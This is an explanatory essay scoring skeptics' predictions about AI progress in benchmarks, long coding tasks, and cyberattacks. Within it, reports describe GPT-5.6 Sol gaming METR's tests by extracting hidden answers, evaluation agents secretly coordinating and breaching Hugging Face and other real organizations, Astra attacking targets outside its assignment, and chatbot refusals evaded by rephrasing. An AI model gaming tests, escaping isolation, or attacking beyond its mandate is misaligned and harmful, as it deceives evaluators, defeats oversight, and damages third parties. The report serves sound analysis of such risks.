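Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so GPT-5 was on the trend or slightly below it. Horowitz and Kahn were right that GPT-5 was a normal advance, but this was weaker evidence about future progress than they thought, because normal advances in this period were large. Further normal advances raised the index slightly more in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra than it had risen in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1.

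### What benchmark scores can hide

A skeptic can accept all of these scores and still object that benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. The questions may have been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, or they may be faulty. Developers may also train models for the kind of task on the test, which would make a high score weak evidence of ability at other tasks.

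Audits support the first two complaints. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix real software bugs, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose those problems for how often models failed them.

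Contamination inflates a model's score, while a test that rejects correct answers lowers it. The FrontierMath errors can also lower scores, since a model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. A skeptic who relies on audits therefore has to accept that some of the models' failures in earlier years may have been caused by flawed benchmarks.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, although Epoch kept some back. That's a reason to give more weight to results on problems no developer has seen. ARC Prize, for example, scored Astra on games it doesn't publish.

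Narrow training is the most serious of the three complaints, and the small models in the table are the evidence for it. *ARC Prize 2025* adds that networks with only 7 million parameters and no general training have become competitive on ARC's static puzzles. A system that can't hold a conversation can therefore do well through skill specific to the puzzles, which Chollet had designed them to prevent.

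The objection isn't enough to defend the claim that language models can't reason, because the frontier models did well on mathematics, grid puzzles and interactive games, and narrow training would have to explain each result separately. But it does limit what anyone can conclude about AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning from other demands, and its post on Astra describes their mechanics and goals as fixed and closed-ended, unlike those of the real world. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in frontier capabilities but declined to call it AGI.

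### Verdicts

The first seven claims in this table are Kannegieter's, from August 2024. The rest are Horowitz and Kahn's, from September 2025.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A" | Held | Still true of ordinary training, though not of facts in the prompt |
| Data augmentation doesn't help with this | Failed | Researchers had a working method by 2024 |
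| GPT-4 stays below 10% accuracy from five digits | Held | It describes one model, and later models lack a comparable test |
| The best ARC score is far below the human average | Held, then overtaken | o3 passed 84% in December 2024 |
| Models can't reason about new problems, an obstacle to AGI by 2027 | Failed | The obstacle did not last as long as the argument needed |
| Scale alone won't produce AGI in three years "without additional innovation" | Not scoreable | The condition was never met |
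| Public training text could run out around 2028 | Open | Progress had not stalled by December 2026 |
| Reasoning is shallow | Held, then overtaken | Astra's FrontierMath result, September 2026 |
| Generalization is brittle | Held, then overtaken | Only for the best models, and only on closed-ended tests |
| Models lack long-term memory | Held | Developers supply it from outside the model |
| Models lack continual learning | Held | No public demonstration in a frontier model |
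| Models lack genuine metacognition | Not scoreable | No threshold for "genuine" |
| GPT-5 was a normal advance | Held | On or slightly below Epoch's trend |

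## Predictions about coding and long tasks

Kannegieter claimed that language models can output snippets of code but fail when asked for a "simple adjustment" based on the same programming language's principles. He also disagreed with Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would take over AI research. He wrote that a research bot that fabricated things even a small share of the time, and then built on them, "would soon be hallucination-filled and useless". He argued that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90% accurate.

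The second claim matters more for what Aschenbrenner expected after AGI. He forecast that AGI would lead to superintelligence by automating AI research, which it could not do if small errors ruined any long piece of work.

### Changing existing code

Like the arithmetic and the puzzles, Kannegieter's coding example was about problems outside the training data. Employers care more about a related skill, changing existing code, because that is much of a programmer's job.

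SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, tests that skill. It gives a model the code of a real project and a bug report or feature request from that project, and the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved 1.96% of the problems. On August 13, 2024, eleven days after Kannegieter's article, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had checked for fairness, and reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2%. Kannegieter's claim was therefore reasonable at the time, since one of the best models on sale still failed about two-thirds of the problems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the same subset.

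The audit OpenAI published in February 2026 makes the later scores hard to interpret, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Contamination is a particular problem here because Kannegieter's claim was about code that a model had not seen. Longer tasks that developers mostly can't train on provide better evidence. A typical task of several hours is to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so a model that could write code but not adjust it would fail at nearly all of these tasks.

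### Errors that build on errors

Simple arithmetic illustrates Kannegieter's argument about the research bot. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate s:

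n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, making them ten times rarer lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long. Kannegieter was right that 90% accuracy per step is far too low for long tasks, but the limit his argument sets on task length rises whenever the error rate falls. It also rises faster than ordinary tests suggest, since an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps.

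The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task, but Kannegieter feared that one fabrication would lead to others. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models had the same problem.

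That is very close to what Kannegieter described, but it did not happen in the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models to find the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers, or that the models stopped referring to their earlier answers.

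In a second test, models received all the words at once, and the score was the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could not get beyond six words. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding up numbers is far easier than research, though, and a model can split a long sum into parts, which it can't do with every task.

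The formula also assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches nine out of ten before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In software, compilers and automated tests catch many errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports, from transcripts of failed runs, that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had just failed. It also reports that agents still struggled in "messier" settings without clear feedback. A made-up finding in a literature review doesn't trigger an error message, so Kannegieter's argument is stronger for research than for code.

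### How METR measures long tasks

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no reliable timings. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

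chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's testers also come to each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

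| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | March 2026, corrected |
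| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that a mathematical penalty had mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the table's values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high.

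A correction of that size hardly affects the trend. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. The individual estimates are much less certain. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min. The estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7 h 11 min when only METR's private tasks are counted, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

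By 2026 METR was running out of long tasks. None would take a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 of the 228 would take eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Cheating then made the numbers even harder to read. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these runs:

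- 11.3 hours if they are failures, METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR leaves them out (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if they are successes

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Kannegieter didn't discuss this kind of failure, in which an agent finds the answer key and produces output that can pass every automatic check but still be useless to the person who asked for the work.

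### The gap between 50% and 80%

The strong form of Kannegieter's argument today, if it has one, is that the headline time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for serious use because few employers would accept work that fails half the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long. In this model, a 200-fold longer horizon means a 200-fold lower error rate per minute, as in the arithmetic above.

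Measured ratios are lower. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) cites its first estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, 4 h 49 min, which used the older set of tasks. The matching 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 below follows from adjustments that METR published in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant error rate | any | | 0.32 |
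| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Part of the gap between newer models' 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve METR fits to their results, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models have become less dependable as they have learned to do harder tasks. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. That change alone would raise the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50%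 horizon above 0.2. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people also lower the 80% horizon.

Differences between tasks explain some of the rest. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon over the whole set is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.22, even though the agent's error rate never changes within any task. METR's data has a similar pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. A company that can identify the tasks in the first group will get far more reliable work than a 50% horizon suggests.

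Ord dropped his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis by Fergus Hamilton in which the error rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. That would be the opposite of what Kannegieter feared. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish that the error rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the error rate within each task is falling, constant or rising.

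Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. If these runs nearly always end the same way, differences between tasks account for most of the shallow curve, and the error rate within a task could even be rising. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the five best models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. That could mean that errors compound, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The finding depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, and in METR's newer data it disappears for tasks with measured human times. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. So it remains unknown whether agents make more errors as a task goes on.

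The 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon by roughly a year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about an hour at 80% reliability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done tasks of that length at 50% a year earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate.

Much less is known about how AI performs at the level of reliability that critical work requires. In a January note, METR said that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Extrapolations differ greatly. For Opus 4.6, Ord's constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. Kannegieter's objection to self-driving cars that are 90% accurate was about this kind of reliability, and METR's measurements are not enough to test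 it.

### Code and research inside the labs

AI companies' own use of agents is evidence from real work, though the companies reporting it sell those agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. This figure reveals little about who decided what to build or how much time people spent checking the code. But a company could not work this way with models that fail at simple adjustments, because nearly all the code it merges has to fit with existing code.

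In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

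These reports contradict the idea that an AI researcher with a small error rate would be useless, since the companies use the agents more and more despite their mistakes. The reports don't contradict everything Kannegieter wrote, because he was discussing models as "independent agents of science", and people at both companies supervise the work and catch some of the errors. METR also wrote in its January note that halving the number of interventions may not halve the human labor, since the remaining failures tend to be more complex.

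*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the best outside test of whether agents can do research independently. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar.

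Two papers are a very small sample, and human researchers' papers get rejected too, but the outcome fits a wider pattern. METR has found that its agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Over a long project, an agent can run every experiment correctly and still fail to produce a result experts would accept.

### More code, few more releases

If agents save them so much work, programmers should be finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarized their findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

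Errors could explain this gap. If AI-written code needs a lot of repair, activity goes up much more than output does. But the same gap would appear even if the code were perfect, because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the planning, review and testing take as long as before. The total time falls to

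0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows about 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to match the result, so this only shows that a bottleneck elsewhere could be enough. It can't show which explanation is right.

The downloads are the harder finding for enthusiasts to explain away. Developers may be releasing software that few people want, or users may have time for only so many programs. Either way, counting code or even releases overstates what AI has added for anyone outside the company that wrote the software. Still, a 30% rise in releases is a large effect for a new tool, and programs that can't adjust code would be unlikely to produce it.

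### Verdicts

Kannegieter made both claims in August 2024. The second needs two verdicts because part of it is about any AI that makes occasional errors and part is about AI that works without people.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models write snippets of code but fail at simple adjustments | Held, then overtaken | GPT-4o failed at most real changes in August 2024, while agents in 2026 do long tasks that consist of such changes |
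| An AI researcher that errs even occasionally would soon be useless | Failed | Fewer errors allow longer tasks, and labs get useful work from agents that still make mistakes |
| AI can't do independent research until hallucinations are solved | Open | People still supervise the labs' agents, and experts rejected both papers in the outside test |

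## Predictions about AI and cyberattacks

Breaking into a computer network resembles METR's long software tasks because it takes many steps, each depending on the last, and an attacker soon finds out whether a step has worked. Agents that got better at software were therefore likely to get better at hacking too, and security officials had to judge how soon. These officials dated their forecasts more carefully than most other skeptics did.

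An attacker usually begins by studying the target, then gets in by deceiving someone who works there or exploiting a flaw in the software. The attacker then moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, which security specialists call lateral movement, and finally steals, encrypts or destroys data. The forecasters agreed that AI would help with some of these steps, but they doubted that it could soon do the hardest ones or carry out a whole attack without a person in charge.

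### Joyce's one-year forecast

In April 2023, Rob Joyce of the NSA was asked about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious files. He "absolutely" believed that ChatGPT would make such messages better. According to the CSIS transcript, he said the technology would not automate all attacks on organizations in the next year, and that someone could not hand it a piece of software and have it find every zero-day. He also said it would not replace hackers "in the near term".

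Joyce's one-year claim held easily. His year ended almost exactly in April 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models' hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* stated that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Neither claim could be proved wrong, because both contained the word "all" and nobody can show that a tool has found every flaw in a program. If Joyce had said that AI would find no zero-days in important software, he would have been proved wrong about 19 months later. In November 2024, Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in a development version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, that the project's existing tests had missed.

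His positive forecasts were more useful. He expected AI to help foreign attackers write convincing English and to give hackers who used it an edge. He also would not have been surprised by examples of weaponized AI within the year. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* reported that attackers of every type, state and criminal, skilled and unskilled, were already using AI to some degree. It is harder to establish whether AI gave them an edge, since the most capable groups may also have been the quickest to adopt new tools.

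### The Atlantic Council's experiment

In *Hacking with AI*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) asked, for each phase of a cyberattack, whether generative AI made skilled attackers better and whether it let unskilled ones do more. The only clear benefit they found for skilled attackers was in social engineering, which means deceiving people, for example through phishing or fake audio and video. They concluded that generative AI did not help either group find vulnerabilities.

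That answer was based on published research. A 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, found no case in which it beat basic tools that scan source code for flaws. A 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 was not significantly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a program that guessed according to how common each flaw was. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities.

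Hamin and Scott ran their own experiment with beginners in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week playing online games that teach the basics of breaking into systems. In one series of levels, they looked for files and passwords on a remote server, and in the other, they tried to get hidden information out of a website. For each level, they used either ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, or Google and other web resources. The researchers recorded how long each level took, how hard the participants found it and what they thought of the tool.

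ChatGPT was much faster than a search engine when a participant needed a single command. It was less helpful with open-ended problems, and its mistakes were hard for a beginner to catch. In one task, participants had to recover text from the code that had encrypted it. ChatGPT suggested reversing the steps in the wrong order and made up results for code it couldn't run. One of its answers had 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. A wrong value misled one participant for more than an hour. ChatGPT often refused to answer questions that sounded like hacking, but participants could usually get an answer by rephrasing them.

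Four people are too few to measure an effect, and GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model after GPT-4 came out that March. Hamin and Scott wrote that repeating the experiment with newer models would be valuable. The problem they observed arose largely because the chatbot could not test its own answers. An agent that runs its code can test a password and try again if it fails, so a wrong answer doesn't mislead the user for an hour.

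Their conclusion that language models did not outperform existing tools was a fair summary of the evidence in February 2024, but Big Sleep made it outdated nine months later. They had called vulnerability discovery a likely area of improvement and rated the risk as high. They also wrote that there was no evidence yet that a language model could complete several phases of an attack unaided, and warned that people sometimes discover a model's abilities only after its release.

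### The NCSC's first forecast

In its assessment of January 24, 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected that only groups with expertise, money and good training data would be able to use AI in more sophisticated ways, and that the most advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

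The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC's glossary describes as a system that transforms society, with AGI as an example. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, that September, but reasoning models do not meet this definition, so the assumption held and the forecast can be scored.

The NCSC's prediction that advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025 seems to have held. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, so an attacker in 2024 would have had to build something better than any model AISI had tested. A state might have done this in secret. The NCSC also never said exactly which uses were "advanced", although it mentioned malware that evades detection. If no such use occurred before 2025, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.09, reading "unlikely" as a 30% probability.

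The reasoning behind the forecast has proved less accurate. NCSC analysts thought that training AI on good data would remain crucial, and that there was a realistic possibility that some states had enough malware to train a model. On this view, attackers would gain an advantage from specialized models trained on private data. But the models best at hacking in 2026 are general ones from commercial developers, and the attackers in the best-documented case so far used a model of this kind.

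### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

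Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second, faster than any human team could. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it and to decide which data to take.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Kannegieter had argued that such fabrication would make an AI useless as a researcher, but an attacker can tolerate a lot of it, because a single working password can make up for many false ones.

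The share of work is a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on people, because one human decision can determine whether any of the thousands of requests an agent sends while scanning a network matter. The figures also come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company named no victims and released no technical traces that would let outsiders check its account.

In its first forecast, which covered the two years to January 2026, the NCSC predicted that AI would give even the most capable states "minimal uplift" in lateral movement. In Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, Claude did much of this work itself. The NCSC's prediction now looks too low, but "uplift" has no unit, and a skilled team might have done the same work more slowly without AI.

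### The forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, four months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the NCSC published its second forecast, which said that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027." Its analysts added that skilled people would still have to be involved, though they would continue to automate parts of an attack. The analysts called this human-machine teaming, which describes GTG-1002 quite well.

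The NCSC was right about the first year. The evidence against the forecast began to arrive in April 2026.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks.

Each of those tasks tests one skill. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test whether a model could combine those skills. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second network, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words).

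| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Full completions | Cooling Tower completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later results. Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to prove that the later version of Mythos Preview was better, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would complete exactly three of ten about as often as exactly six. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

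These networks were easier targets than most companies' networks would be. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

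### How fast hacking ability grew

AISI also estimates 80% time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

A change in the doubling time makes a very large difference to a forecast. If a horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

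2^(m/d)

The NCSC made its forecast in May 2025, about 32 months before the end of 2027. Over that period, a doubling time of eight months gives 16-fold growth, and one of 4.7 months gives about 110-fold growth. An analyst who relied on the slower trend could reasonably have concluded that full automation would not arrive by the end of 2027.

AISI acknowledges weaknesses in the newer trend. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and otherwise relied on experts' estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure how good the best models are. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. To check whether any one model was driving the trend before Mythos Preview,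 AISI left out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### Mythos Preview's zero-days

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations the model and up to $100 million in credits so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Some people dismissed this as marketing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills that the argument had treated as one. One is finding a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code. The other is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that mistake, for instance to run the attacker's program on the victim's machine.

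Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models equal, partly because they used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

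The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The model also found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated it as good as an elite security researcher. But the organizations had also begun searching much harder, with a lot of free computing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

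The best counterexample is curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most closely checked software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier tools. Mythos Preview's result was disappointing, but it gives skeptics little support, because it suggests that earlier AI tools were already very good at this work. Two years before, Hamin and Scott had found no sign that AI tools were any better than ordinary scanners.

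Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and more accurately identified which flaws were serious. It can also confirm that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit, which saves human experts the time of checking each report.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out a breach of Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI. The breach took place between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16.

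The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

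The target was a real company with real defenses, and no person appears to have chosen it or directed the attack. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended, which supports that reading. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

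A criminal could not easily repeat the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had supplied the models and the computing power to run hundreds of agents at once, and had assigned those agents hacking tasks. An outsider would need comparable models without the safeguards that developers put on their public versions.

OpenAI treated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as more dangerous still, and on September 1, 2026 named it the company's first Critical model for cyber. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify risky abilities. In the version published in April 2025, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI may have applied a different definition to Astra, because it had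 said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. It had first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. The version of Astra on general release refuses advanced hacking requests.

AISI tested an earlier version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW reported in September that in 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3% of runs.

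### Whether the May 2025 forecast failed

The NCSC's sentence has four loose terms, and the verdict depends on how one reads them.

"Development" could mean that someone has shown such an attack is possible, or that attackers have started using it. The document is a threat assessment, and the surrounding sentences are about what skilled attackers will do, which favors the second meaning. In ordinary English, though, a weapon has been developed once it works, even if no one has used it.

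The forecast was about "end-to-end" cyberattacks, which is a reason not to count AISI's simulation against it. The simulation, The Last Ones, starts with the model already inside the network, so it doesn't test whether the model can break in. The breach of Hugging Face began outside the network.

The simulation is also a weak example of an "advanced" attack, because AISI described the network as small and undefended. Hugging Face was a harder target. But the NCSC didn't define "advanced", and someone could argue that an attack by hundreds of agents was persistent but not advanced.

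"To 2027" could mean the start or the end of 2027. In its press release *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the NCSC wrote of "the next two years", which would run to May 2027. The 2024 assessment used "to 2025" for a forecast that covered two years from January 2024, so the phrase seems to have included nearly all of 2025. The end of 2027 is therefore probably closer to what the analysts meant.

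| What counts as the event | First case | If the period ends as 2027 begins | If it ends in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working demonstration, even in simulation | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Failed, score 0.49 | Failed, score 0.49 |
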